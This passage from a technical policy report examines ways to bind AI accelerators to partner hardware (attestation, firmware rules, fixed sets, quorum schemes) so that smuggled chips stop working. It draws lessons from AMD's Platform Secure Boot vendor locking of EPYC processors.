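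These results are encouraging for binding, but the researchers did not test the most important case, moving a chip to another genuine board of the same model. A smuggled module would probably be installed on such a board, whereas the strange boards in the test came from a different fabricator. Boards from a single batch did differ, with a 20.5% variation in electrical impedance at the main resonance, but the researchers did not swap chips between them. Thirty successes in 30 attempts are also compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The ageing test covered eight boards for at most 40 hours at 80°C, and a large accelerator probably disturbs its power supply far more than a development board does.

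*A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that measures a connection instead of the power supply. Small irregularities along a wire reflect part of every signal, and the pattern of reflections differs from wire to wire. A processor and a memory module each record the pattern of the wire between them at enrolment, then keep measuring it while data flows. If the pattern changes, the processor stops using the memory and the memory blocks access. The prototype detected when the chip at the far end was replaced with another of the same model.

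Its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was below 0.06% at room temperature. It rose to 0.14% when the temperature swung between 23°C and 75°C, and to 0.27% under vibration. The experiment used six 25-centimetre lines on one custom board. At 0.06%, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators that each ran one check a day would produce up to 60 false alarms daily, and at 0.27% about 270. Acting only on several failures in a row would cut these numbers sharply if the errors were independent, but heat and vibration would probably affect consecutive readings in the same way. Unplugging and reseating a module might also change the reflections at the connector, so routine maintenance could look like a theft.

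Xu and colleagues argue that the stored fingerprint does not need to be kept secret, because an attacker cannot make another wire match it. That is an advantage over a shared secret. However, their design protects an owner from intruders. If the owner is the adversary, the accelerator must also prevent anyone from replacing the old fingerprint with a measurement of the new board.

### What current accelerators already have

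NVIDIA's H100 already has most of the parts for the accelerator's side of a binding check, but they are designed to prove the chip's identity to others rather than to check the host's. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works in confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from whoever runs the server. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses. At start-up, the chip combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Five certificates link the second key to NVIDIA's root.

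The accelerator and host communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF that lets devices prove their identity to each other and set up encrypted sessions. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, NVIDIA's driver on the host is the SPDM requester and the accelerator is the responder. Software on the host evaluates the attestation report, and if the report passes, the user can put the accelerator into its READY state.

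This arrangement makes sense for confidential computing, because the customer wants an honest check. In a smuggling case, the machine's owner wants to skip the check, and can do so by installing a driver that ignores a failed result, because the owner controls the operating system. Even a tamper-proof partner would not help if it reported to that driver, since the owner can make the host report "yes" regardless. For binding, the accelerator has to create the nonce, check the answer and refuse to work if the check fails, all inside its own package. The host can carry the messages because it cannot forge the signature.

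Confidential computing also does not protect against denial of service, as Gu and colleagues note, since anyone who runs a server can switch it off. Binding, by contrast, aims to deny service to the person running the server.

Some newer features come closer to a refusal. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Its confidential computing mode encrypts the link to the main processor and the fast links between accelerators. Encrypted links could replace repeated challenges, because a chip without the session key can't read or forge the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggested occasional random challenges as a fallback for chips without encryption hardware, but expected them to be less secure. A genuine partner could keep answering the challenges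 while the accelerator exchanged its data with other equipment.

None of this ties the accelerator to one host. As *C8s* (2026) explains, an accelerator in confidential mode needs a processor that supports confidential computing, but it does not need a particular one. The processor also anchors trust in this arrangement, whereas binding would need the accelerator to do so. Confidential mode is optional too, so a smuggler who has no need to hide data from the server's operator can leave it off and use the accelerator normally.

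Potential partners also have keys. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network adapter, the ConnectX-9, that has a factory certificate in one slot and other slots for certificates from the customer. Someone enrolling a server on site could use a customer slot to record where the adapter belongs. NVIDIA also ships switch trays with an attestation key in a TPM, a small security chip common in ordinary computers. NVIDIA's external roots of trust, which are separate security chips, are less flexible because NVIDIA supports only certificates that lead back to its own root. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, allows organisations to issue device identity certificates under their own root keys, which could eventually let a server maker or owner vouch for a partner. However, a certificate only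 identifies a device and does not make an accelerator stop running.

The main missing piece is a rule in the accelerator's firmware that refuses work when the partner's answer is absent or wrong. This rule would have to run at every start, not only in confidential mode. The accelerator would also need protected storage for the pairing record and would have to act as the requester in exchanges with its partner. Petrie estimates that a block that generates nonces and verifies signatures would need about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, but nobody has publicly shown such a block working in an accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes on-chip metering, with Petrie's design as one example, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

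Firmware is the natural place for the binding rule. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an owner can easily replace ordinary software but not firmware protected by secure boot. Adding or removing the rule would therefore require the chip maker's cooperation.

Older firmware is a weak point in this plan. On the H100, the driver loads part of the firmware onto the chip each time the system initialises, and the chip verifies NVIDIA's signature before running it. An owner could supply an old release that has a valid signature but no binding rule. Rollback protection prevents this by rejecting any release whose version number is below a minimum stored in secure memory. New accelerators could leave the factory with that minimum already set. Accelerators already in use would first need an update, which a smuggler would have no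 reason to install.

### Keys that have to last

A public key in mask ROM or fuses stays for the life of the chip, and designers choose its algorithm well before the first sale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerators takes one to four years. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that an older generation remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The algorithm must therefore stay secure for at least four to eight years, plus the time between the chip's launch and its successor's. Less demanding users keep chips longer, and in 2025 repair shops in Shenzhen were still fixing A100s, which launched in 2020.

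An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could defeat the binding without opening a chip. Calculating priv(P) would let the attacker run the eight accelerators enrolled with one baseboard elsewhere. With priv(M), the attacker could sign a pairing record for any accelerator and any partner. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key would be the most useful, because the attacker could use it to sign firmware that has no binding check.

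Petrie considers two ways an attacker might do this. A state may secretly know of a weakness in a widely used algorithm, or someone may build a quantum computer powerful enough to work out the private keys. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published standards for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. A software update cannot replace a weakened algorithm that is part of an accelerator's wiring. Relying on these signatures alone would therefore be hard to justify for a bound accelerator that has yet to enter production.

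Post-quantum signatures take more space than elliptic-curve ones. A common elliptic-curve scheme has 64-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, has 1,312-byte public keys and 2,420-byte signatures. The accelerator's fuses need only hold a 32-byte fingerprint of the public key, because the partner can send the full key at start-up. SLH-DSA, another US standard, has very short public keys, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes and take much longer to produce. Its security depends on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. SLH-DSA would suit pairing records, which the manufacturer signs once, while ML-DSA would suit the partner's frequent answers.

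Petrie proposes mixing methods so that a breakthrough against one does not unlock the chip. Some blocks would use post-quantum signatures and others a 256-bit shared secret. Petrie also describes a block with no cryptography, in which the chip and the authority share 10,000 secret bits and each reply reveals 50 of them. That works for a monthly licence, but a binding check every minute would expose most of the bits within a few hours. An accelerator could instead require two signatures from different mathematical families, so that an attacker would have to break both, but a fault in either one would stop a legitimate machine.

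If the accelerator verifies its partner's responses in firmware, the manufacturer can later change the algorithm for those responses with an update. The chip accepts an update only if its signature verifies against the firmware key fixed at manufacture, so the manufacturer needs to choose that key most carefully of all.

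## Should the partner be a board, a server or a cluster?

An accelerator can run the same signature exchange with a chip on its baseboard, with the server's main processor or with another server across the room. The choice of partner determines which forms of smuggling the check can stop (separate accelerators, baseboards with their modules attached, or complete servers) and which everyday maintenance jobs require re-pairing.

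The comparison below assumes unit-level binding and an accelerator that enrolled with its partner before anyone diverted it.

### From baseboard to cluster

The smallest practical partner is a security chip on the baseboard, which would only stop people from moving accelerator modules individually. If the baseboard broke, an honest owner's eight working modules would all lose their partner. The eight modules could instead act as one another's partners. This would stop the same moves, and a technician could transfer all eight to a new baseboard without re-pairing them.

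Binding to the server's main processor would also stop baseboards like the ones in Operation Gatekeeper. But many server processors sit in sockets, so a smuggler who strips a server could pack its processor in the same box as the baseboard. A security chip soldered to the server's main circuit board would be harder to bring along because of the bulk of the board. In NVIDIA's GB200 systems, the accelerators and the Grace processor share one board, so the distinction between board and processor disappears. The next larger unit in these systems is a rack that connects 72 accelerators.

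With a cluster as the partner, an accelerator checks for accelerators in other servers, so a single server taken out of the room would not run. Technicians could rearrange parts freely inside the cluster. However, a server would not start without the others, for instance on a test bench, and a network fault could keep working machines idle.

Seven ordinary operations show what each choice costs the owner:

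1. fitting a new accelerator;
2. moving an accelerator to another server in the same cluster;
3. replacing a baseboard and keeping its accelerators;
4. replacing a main processor;
5. moving a full baseboard to another server in the same cluster;
6. moving or selling one server out of the cluster;
7. starting a server while the cluster's network is down.

| Partner | Separate accelerator | Full baseboard | Complete server | Operations obstructed |
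|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip on the baseboard | Stops | Runs | Runs | 3 (nos. 1, 2, 3) |
| Other accelerators on the baseboard | Stops | Runs | Runs | 2 (nos. 1, 2) |
| Server's main processor | Stops | Stops | Runs | 4 (nos. 1, 2, 4, 5) |
| Accelerators in other servers | Stops | Stops | Stops, unless enough of the cluster moves too | 3 (nos. 1, 6, 7) |

A larger partner blocks more kinds of smuggling, but it does not always obstruct more maintenance. Of the options, the main processor obstructs the most operations. The other accelerators on the baseboard obstruct fewer than a chip on the baseboard does, and they stop the same moves. This count gives all seven operations equal weight, although they differ in frequency and impact. Fitting a new accelerator is probably among the most common, and every option obstructs it. A network fault is rarer but could stop hundreds of accelerators at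 once.

In the known smuggling cases, moving from a baseboard partner to a processor partner would have changed little. As far as the chips in Epoch AI's list can be sorted, about half were in complete servers, and under 2% were on baseboards or were separate accelerators. The cluster option covers complete servers, but only those that have already joined a cluster, and the servers in the Supermicro-linked case apparently had not.

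### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Researchers have already proposed tying accelerators together in groups, though mainly to limit the training of large AI models. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 working paper on technical features that might exempt some chips from export restrictions. In Ansari's summary, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance, and its connections to everything else would be slow. A buyer could use each group for modest jobs but could not easily combine many groups into a supercomputer.

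O'Gara and colleagues describe how this might work in hardware. The chips come assembled in a group, often called a pod, and each is allowed to connect only to the others. A root of trust protects the list of members. The chips also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and shut down if they find one.

The right speed limit for the outside connection is less settled. Ansari traces one figure, less than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s), to a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. An H100's fast links to other accelerators carry about 900 GB/s. Ansari grades limits built into the chip as speculative, the lowest of four feasibility grades, but considers limiting cluster size with equipment outside the chip a nearer prospect.

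Binding would stop a removed chip from doing any work, whereas a fixed set restricts which chips may work together and need not stop a chip from working alone. If a smuggler removed one B200 from its set, the chip's 180 gigabytes of memory could still hold a model of about 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at two bytes each, and the chip could run that model to answer questions. It would be nearly useless for training a large model with other chips, but it would still have resale value.

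The second proposal that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, the adjustable cap, replaces the list of members with a limit on how many other chips each chip will communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change the cap. Chips check the current cap from time to time and reduce their connections if the regulator has lowered it.

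The cap lets honest owners swap chips without naming the new ones in advance, but it lets smugglers do the same. Eight accelerators stolen from eight servers could form a new group of eight in another country, whereas under a fixed set each would reject the other seven. A cap is therefore a weak defence against relocation unless the regulator can also lower it for chips that have gone missing.

Counting each chip's connections would not limit the size of a cluster. A thousand accelerators can be connected in a ring, each to only two neighbours, and pass data around until it reaches them all. Common training software already combines results this way. The chips must therefore agree on which chips are in the whole group. That is difficult with existing equipment because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices.

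*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches a version that handles this. Each accelerator has a secure processor beside it and communicates slowly by default. When an owner wants a small cluster, the chips confirm to one another that they all have the same list of members and that their combined computing speed is below a threshold. Traffic to the outside stays slow, though the limit might apply to the average over several days so that the owner can load data quickly at the start of a job. Backups could travel faster if they were encrypted so that only the same cluster could read them.

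These proposals would serve different policies. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes fixed sets as a possible condition for easier exports. US rules of January 2025 let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in less trusted countries but restore the higher limit for chips with certified security features, which could include sale in fixed sets. Burga would exclude China from this arrangement because a determined state might defeat the features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets in a plan for a worldwide halt to training above a certain scale.

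### Encrypted links

Both a fixed set and a cap require accelerators to reject data from chips outside the group, which encryption can enforce. The members of a set first prove their identities to one another and agree on secret session keys. Each then encrypts the data it sends over its fast links, so a chip outside the set can't read the traffic or add to it. To enforce a cap, the key issuer would give keys to only the permitted number of chips.

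Encrypting the data takes some computing power if the accelerator has no dedicated circuit for it. Petrie and colleagues estimate about 60 operations per byte. At 900 GB/s, that is 5.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, or roughly 3% of what an H100 can do. The estimate excludes the work of checking that nobody has altered the data. Blackwell accelerators can already encrypt the links between them in confidential mode, so newer chips may need less additional hardware.

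Encryption cannot close every route between sets. An accelerator's results must eventually reach a user in readable form, so the set needs an exit, and the owner could use it to carry data to another set. O'Gara and colleagues describe one such route through the server's main processor, over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a processor and its expansion cards. They suggest adding delay to that connection. The speed limit therefore has to cover every exit from the set, including those for storage and users. Even then, a few compromised members could act as a bridge between sets.

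### Training over slow links

A more basic objection is that large-scale training may not need fast links between groups of chips. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed for the model, to keep the copies identical. A method called DiLoCo lets each group take many steps on its own, often hundreds, before the groups combine their changes, so they communicate far less.

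Distributed training was already a recognised threat to cluster limits in 2025. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warned in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that it could make training harder to detect and shut down, although they expected export controls to remain relevant. According to Ansari, start-ups had by then trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. RAND, where the fixed set originated, has since published *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report on what these methods could offer European developers.

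*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth two data centres need to keep their chips computing 90% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model. The figures are in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and 1 GB/s equals 8 Gbit/s.

| Method | Steps of 1 second | Steps of 5 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 183 | 37 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.0 | 0.59 |
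| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit compression | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Both DiLoCo versions would fit well within a limit of 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s), even if it applied to an entire set. If it applied to each chip separately, a set of 256 accelerators could send 2,048 Gbit/s, about 11 times what ordinary training of this model requires. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 500-billion-parameter model would need between 15 and 300 Gbit/s with DiLoCo, depending on the step time and compression. A limit of 1 GB/s on the whole set would slow its training, but the same limit on each chip would not.

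The method also works across sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Its results on standard tests matched those of training in one data centre. Both models are small by current standards, so these results do not show how well the largest models would train this way.

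A much lower limit might still work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested such a limit on two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while answering users' text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second. With DiLoCo, which combined the results every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) still detected it easily, because it came in bursts of up to 0.2 GB/s.

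The 1 GB/s limit, a thousand times looser than the alarm, would not have slowed the bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time. That is clearly true of the ordinary run, whose 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to send. The DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, so the limit may only delay training for a small model. They also ran the monitor as ordinary software, which a server's owner could easily falsify, and they did not test training methods that need less communication.

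Such a low limit also hinders legitimate work. Loading a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would take nearly eight days at 1 MB/s and one byte per parameter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for rare bursts, or a trusted server that checks a model before passing it on at full speed.

Memory may be a harder limit to get around than bandwidth. DiLoCo generally requires each group of chips to hold a complete copy of the model and the extra data used in training, which together take roughly 8 to 16 bytes per parameter. Eight B200s have 1.44 terabytes of memory, enough for 90 to 180 billion parameters if they store nothing else. A set of 256 could hold about 3 to 6 trillion. If the model does not fit, the owner has to divide each copy among several sets, which must then exchange data within every training step.

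Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a design based on this constraint. Lucid, which develops such verification systems, would put 72 accelerators in each pod, limit the whole pod to 1 Gbit/s and send users' requests to pods at random, so that one pod could not reliably pass data to another. It estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters would then take at least 350 times as much computing time. The design is untested, and the estimate is for a model about ten times larger than Lucid believes the biggest current ones to be. The increase in computing time shrinks in proportion as the limit rises. At 1 GB/s per chip, a pod could send 576 Gbit/s, and the estimated increase would disappear.

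Smaller sets would therefore work better than large ones against training over slow links, but they would also restrict more customers. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar choice for clusters that governments leave unmonitored. Its suggestions include limiting their memory and lowering the cap on their size, though a lower cap would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer.

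The objection applies to fixed sets and caps because they leave every chip running. A rule that stops an accelerator from computing at all when it fails its binding check avoids this problem, because slow links only help an owner combine chips that work.

### A quorum of partners

A fixed set becomes a form of binding if its members also refuse to run when too many of the others are missing. The quorum rule below illustrates the idea and is not a published design. Petrie and colleagues use similar arithmetic to require that *k* out of *n* authorised parties approve a firmware update.

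Suppose the eight accelerators in a server enrol with one another, so *n* = 8. Each runs only if at least *k* = 5 of the eight, counting itself, are present and answer fresh challenges. Up to three can fail, and the other five continue to work. The outcome of a theft depends on how many accelerators the thief takes:

| Accelerators taken | Do the taken ones run? | Do the remaining ones run? |
|---:|---|---|
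| 1 to 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |
| 5 to 7 | Yes | No |
| 8 | Yes | None remain |

The eight accelerators cannot be divided into two working groups. This holds whenever *k* is greater than *n*/2, because two separate groups would need at least 2*k* accelerators, which is more than the *n* that exist. If *k* is *n*/2 or less, two groups are possible. With *k* = 4, for instance, a dishonest operator could sell four accelerators and keep four, and all eight would run.

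The threshold *k* must be at least a majority, but raising it further reduces the number of failures the set can tolerate. The set tolerates *n* − *k* failures and makes any theft of up to *k* − 1 accelerators worthless. These two numbers add to *n* − 1, which is seven here. Raising *k* from 5 to 7 would make a theft of six worthless but leave room for only one failure.

Allowing some accelerators to be missing makes server starts much more reliable. If each accelerator has an independent 1% chance of being unavailable when the server starts, requiring all eight would again cause about one start in 13 to fail. If only five are required (*k* = 5), a start fails only when four or more are unavailable, which happens about once in 1.5 million starts. Real faults are less independent, since one broken power supply or switch can affect several accelerators.

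The rule also depends on every member having the same list. If a technician replaces three accelerators and the old ones remain on some lists, there are eleven possible members, and five is no longer a majority. Each replacement therefore has to remove an old member as well as add a new one.

### When all the partners move

Shipping a complete server defeats the quorum rule, because all eight accelerators leave together, and it also defeats binding to a baseboard chip or a main processor. Binding can affect these shipments only if the partner is expensive to move. One way to make it so is to spread the quorum over many servers. In a cluster of 32 servers with *k* = 17, a smuggler would have to take at least 17. At the $280,000 per server in the order that Lui is accused of smuggling, those would cost about $4.8 million. That would deter someone with one or two servers to sell, but it would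 hardly hinder a group like the one in the Supermicro-linked case, which allegedly moved $510 million worth in a few weeks, or about 1,800 servers at the same price. The quorum would have to cover thousands of servers to exceed a shipment of that size, and the owner could then not sell or relocate even a large part of the cluster without re-pairing it.

The partner could also be a device that stays in the building. If it were small, the owner could pack it with the servers, so someone else would have to keep it, such as the data centre's landlord or the chip's manufacturer. The owner might still move the accelerators to another country and connect them to the device over a network. To prevent that, the accelerator or the device would have to measure how long the other takes to answer, which would turn the arrangement into a location check.

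A separate location check does not depend on which parts are moved together, and O'Gara and colleagues expect training over slow links to affect such checks less than cluster limits. Binding could reduce the number of accelerators that need checking. Under the five-of-eight rule, at most three accelerators can be outside the working group, so any four must include at least one member of it. If all eight had to be present, locating one would be enough to locate the server.

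## What happened when server processors were locked to one maker's boards?

AMD's EPYC server processors are the nearest thing on sale to a bound accelerator. Their Platform Secure Boot (PSB) feature lets a server maker lock a processor permanently to that maker's boards. AMD built PSB to protect servers from altered firmware, not to control where processors end up. But locked EPYCs have been in circulation since at least 2018, so there is some evidence of how binding chips to one maker's boards affects repair and resale.

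### A lock that closes at the first start

An EPYC processor contains a small security processor with its own operating system, which runs before the main cores do. AMD explained the lock in a statement to ServeTheHome in September 2020, and a security firm later examined it on laptops in IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024). Together they give the following sequence:

1. AMD ships the processor unlocked, so it can start in any maker's compatible board.
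2. Someone installs it in a board with PSB enabled. At the first start, one-time fuses in the processor tie it to the key with which the board's maker signs firmware.
3. At every later start, the security processor holds back the main cores. It compares AMD's root key with a fingerprint inside the chip, uses that key to verify the maker's key, and uses the maker's key to verify the first part of the board's firmware.
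4. If everything verifies and the key belongs to the maker recorded in the fuses, the main cores start, and the first part of the firmware verifies the next. Otherwise the server does not start.

Enrolment therefore happens automatically with the first partner that asks for it, and nobody outside the server has to approve it.

All of a maker's boards can share one signing key, so a locked processor still works in another board from the same maker. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* explains that locking processors to one individual board would be impractical because they would become worthless when the board failed. A server board might cost $600 and its two processors $10,000.

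The rules for moving a processor are simple, provided that the new board supports the model:

| Processor | Dell board with PSB | Lenovo board with PSB | Board without PSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Starts, then locked to Dell | Starts, then locked to Lenovo | Starts, stays unlocked |
| Locked to Dell | Starts | Does not start | Does not start |
| Locked to Lenovo | Does not start | Starts | Does not start |

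The check is simpler than the challenge and response an accelerator could use. The board has no private key and only stores firmware that its maker signed earlier, which anyone can copy. Dell's firmware would still carry a valid signature on a Supermicro board, but it probably wouldn't run the board properly, because Dell wrote it for different hardware. PSB works as a lock partly because of this incompatibility.

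### From one odd test to common practice

ServeTheHome found the lock by accident in 2018 while reviewing a Dell PowerEdge R7415 server. It tested an EPYC 7251, a low-end eight-core processor, in the server, and afterwards the processor would not work in its other test systems. The site could swap processors freely between Supermicro and Tyan servers, but not once they had been in the Dell. Laboratories and resellers were running into the same problem.

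Two years later, ServeTheHome briefly mentioned the lock in another Dell review, and the messages it received suggested that many buyers had never heard of the lock. When it asked the companies, AMD confirmed that the fuses were permanent. In a reply printed in ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, Dell acknowledged the "tradeoff" that a locked processor would work only in another PowerEdge server. Dell considered reuse in other brands a fairly limited need among customers retiring old equipment, and chose to "err on the side of security".

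Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) at first confirmed that it also used PSB. On 9 September 2020, after the article had appeared, it corrected itself and said that it did not burn its key into AMD processors. Buyers of used parts had little chance of knowing which makers locked their processors when a server maker could be mistaken about its own products.

Lenovo confirmed in April 2021 that it used the lock in its EPYC servers, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. A customer had already reported locked Threadripper Pro processors in the company's P620 workstations. By December, the lock was also in a small office desktop, the ThinkCentre M75q. One owner found that the desktop displayed a warning about a newly fitted processor and had a setting to leave future ones unlocked. But the processor that came with the machine was already locked and would not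 start in another maker's board.

Lenovo told IOActive that PSB became standard on all its consumer laptops in 2022. Other makers were slower, and almost none of the laptops IOActive tested had it enabled. Acer replied that PSB was optional, and Huawei had no plans to add it to its early AMD models. Even where PSB was on, the maker could undermine it. On one Lenovo laptop, Lenovo's own later checks failed to cover part of the firmware, a problem it has since addressed with updates.

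The lock is still in use. In March 2026, Dell's support pages listed an error message for a processor that is "not properly fused". PSB does not prevent a processor swap between two PowerEdge servers, although Dell's leaflet *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* makes it sound like unit-level binding by summarising it as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps".

### Safer firmware and riskier spare parts

The argument for PSB is that malicious firmware is hard to remove. Firmware runs before the operating system, so an intruder who alters it can bypass security software and remain after the owner reinstalls everything else. IOActive notes that such an implant can also be designed to survive ordinary firmware updates. A processor with PSB will not run the altered code. ServeTheHome says that large customers were asking for this protection and that AMD was not trying to harm the used market.

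PSB offers less protection against someone who can open the machine. AMD's statement mentions remote attackers, while Dell says PSB defends against "remote and local" ones. But 3mdeb's *But can it run coreboot* (2024), slides by firmware engineers, points out that anyone can bypass PSB on a socketed desktop by replacing the processor. A new processor has no record of which maker's firmware it must run.

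Some coverage, including Klotz's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering*, described the lock as a measure against theft. AMD did not give that purpose in its statement. The lock makes a stolen processor harder to sell, since the buyer needs a server of the right brand, but it does nothing if the thief takes the whole server.

Locking mostly hurts people who buy the processors secondhand. Some companies order a server with a cheap processor, replace it with a better one from another seller and sell the original. Recyclers take retired servers apart because the processors and memory are often worth more separately, especially when the server was built for one cloud company's data centres. Both trades depend on processors that work in any compatible board. A locked processor looks exactly like an unlocked one, so a buyer whose server won't start may well conclude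 that the processor is dead. ServeTheHome suggested recording which machine each processor came from, but sellers in the used market were not doing this in 2020.

ServeTheHome also expected more electronic waste. Dell answered that it had recycling programmes and was committed to reusing materials. But recycling a processor for its metals wastes most of its value if the lock is the only thing wrong with it.

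Sellers have adapted by labelling locked processors in their listings. TheServerStore's *AMD EPYC 7742 2.25GHz 64 Core 256MB 225W SP3 CPU (Dell Locked)* listed a refurbished 64-core processor for $426.99. In April 2026, IT Creations' *AMD EPYC 64 CORE PROCESSOR 7742 2.25GHZ BASE / 3.4GHZ MAX* listed the same model, new and with a Dell part number, for $1,320. In June, Alta Technologies' *Dell 100-000000075 2.9GHZ/128MB/225W/32C EPYC 7542 ** DELL LOCKED* listed a used 32-core processor for $599.99.

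It is hard to tell from such prices how much value the lock destroys. The two asking prices for the 64-core model differ by a factor of three, partly because one processor is new and may never have been in a server. A fair comparison would need locked and unlocked copies of the same model, in the same condition and on sale at the same time. TechRadar suggested in 2026 that the risk of receiving a locked part puts buyers off independent sellers of EPYC processors, which would lower the price of unlocked ones too. It gave this as one possible reason for a steep discount on a new 192-core model, along with excess stock and cancelled orders.

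None of the companies has described a way to unlock a processor, and a blown fuse cannot be reset. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* proposed letting owners permanently release the lock by blowing the remaining fuses. The processor could never use PSB again but would start in any board with PSB turned off. It still would not work in a server that requires PSB, which could surprise a buyer. ServeTheHome had earlier suggested putting a visible fuse on the outside of the processor so that buyers could see its status.

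### Locks that stay with the board

Server makers can verify firmware without restricting the processor. HPE puts its fuses in the baseboard management controller, a separate chip that administrators use to control a server remotely. HPE designs this chip, which allows only authenticated firmware to run. If the board fails, the root of trust stays on it, and the processors can move to any compatible board, regardless of maker.

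Boot Guard, Intel's equivalent of PSB, stores a fingerprint of the computer maker's public key in a support chip rather than in the processor, according to Intel's own documents. *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the maker burns the fingerprint into fuses in this chip, the Platform Controller Hub (PCH), during manufacturing. The PCH is soldered to the board on desktops and on the Xeon servers of that period. The paper covers three generations of processors, Comet Lake, Tiger Lake and Alder Lake. *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty and Moyal, 2019) describes the same arrangement for two earlier generations.

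The timing differs too. Intel tells makers to write and lock these fuses before they ship the machine, so an owner who installs a new processor does not trigger any locking. On an AMD system, the locking can happen years later, when someone tests a spare processor in a Dell server.

Intel's newest servers may not keep this advantage. The open-source firmware project coreboot describes the Xeon 6 as a design without the support chip (PCH). SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 11 Granite Rapids Based Xeon 600 Workstation CPUs* (2026) notes that the workstation versions, unlike the server ones, need that chip to start. Intel (2024) says that Boot Guard covers servers as well as personal computers, but its papers on the older chips do not show where a Xeon 6 server stores the maker's fingerprint. If the processor stores it, Intel owners could face the same restrictions as AMD owners. ServeTheHome predicted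 in 2020 that Intel would have to move in this direction as support chips disappeared.

### Signed lists of parts

Server makers also use a milder form of control, in which they record a machine's parts and let the customer decide how to respond to a change. Under Dell's version, Secured Component Verification, Dell lists the identities of a server's main parts, such as the processors, memory, drives and network cards, and signs the list as a certificate before the server leaves the factory. When the server arrives, the customer runs a program that compares the installed parts with the certificate and reports a mismatch if any part is missing, added or substituted.

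The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM security chip, has defined a common format for such lists, the platform certificate. The certificate refers to the machine's TPM, so nobody can pass off a copy as the list for a machine with a different TPM. After a repair, an authorised party can issue a further certificate that records only what changed, without replacing the original.

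These lists are only as reliable as the identities on them, so a part's signed response to a challenge is better evidence than a reported serial number. In either case, a mismatch produces a report but does not by itself stop the server.

Signed lists therefore cause owners little trouble but do little to prevent smuggling. If someone removes an accelerator, the list stays with the server and can show that the accelerator is missing. The list doesn't show where the accelerator went or stop it from working there. A pairing record would contain similar information, but a bound accelerator would use it to block operation in another host.

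A list could still help an inspector faced with dummies like those in the Supermicro-linked case. It would mainly help with parts that cannot produce their own attestation, since fresh attestation from the accelerators would already expose a dummy.

### What accelerators would need to do differently

AMD's design is awkward for server owners because it permanently restricts an expensive part that is meant to be movable. For export control, that is the right part to restrict. A lock on the board, like HPE's or Intel's, interferes least with repair and resale, but it is useless for binding because it would stay behind when a smuggler took the accelerator.

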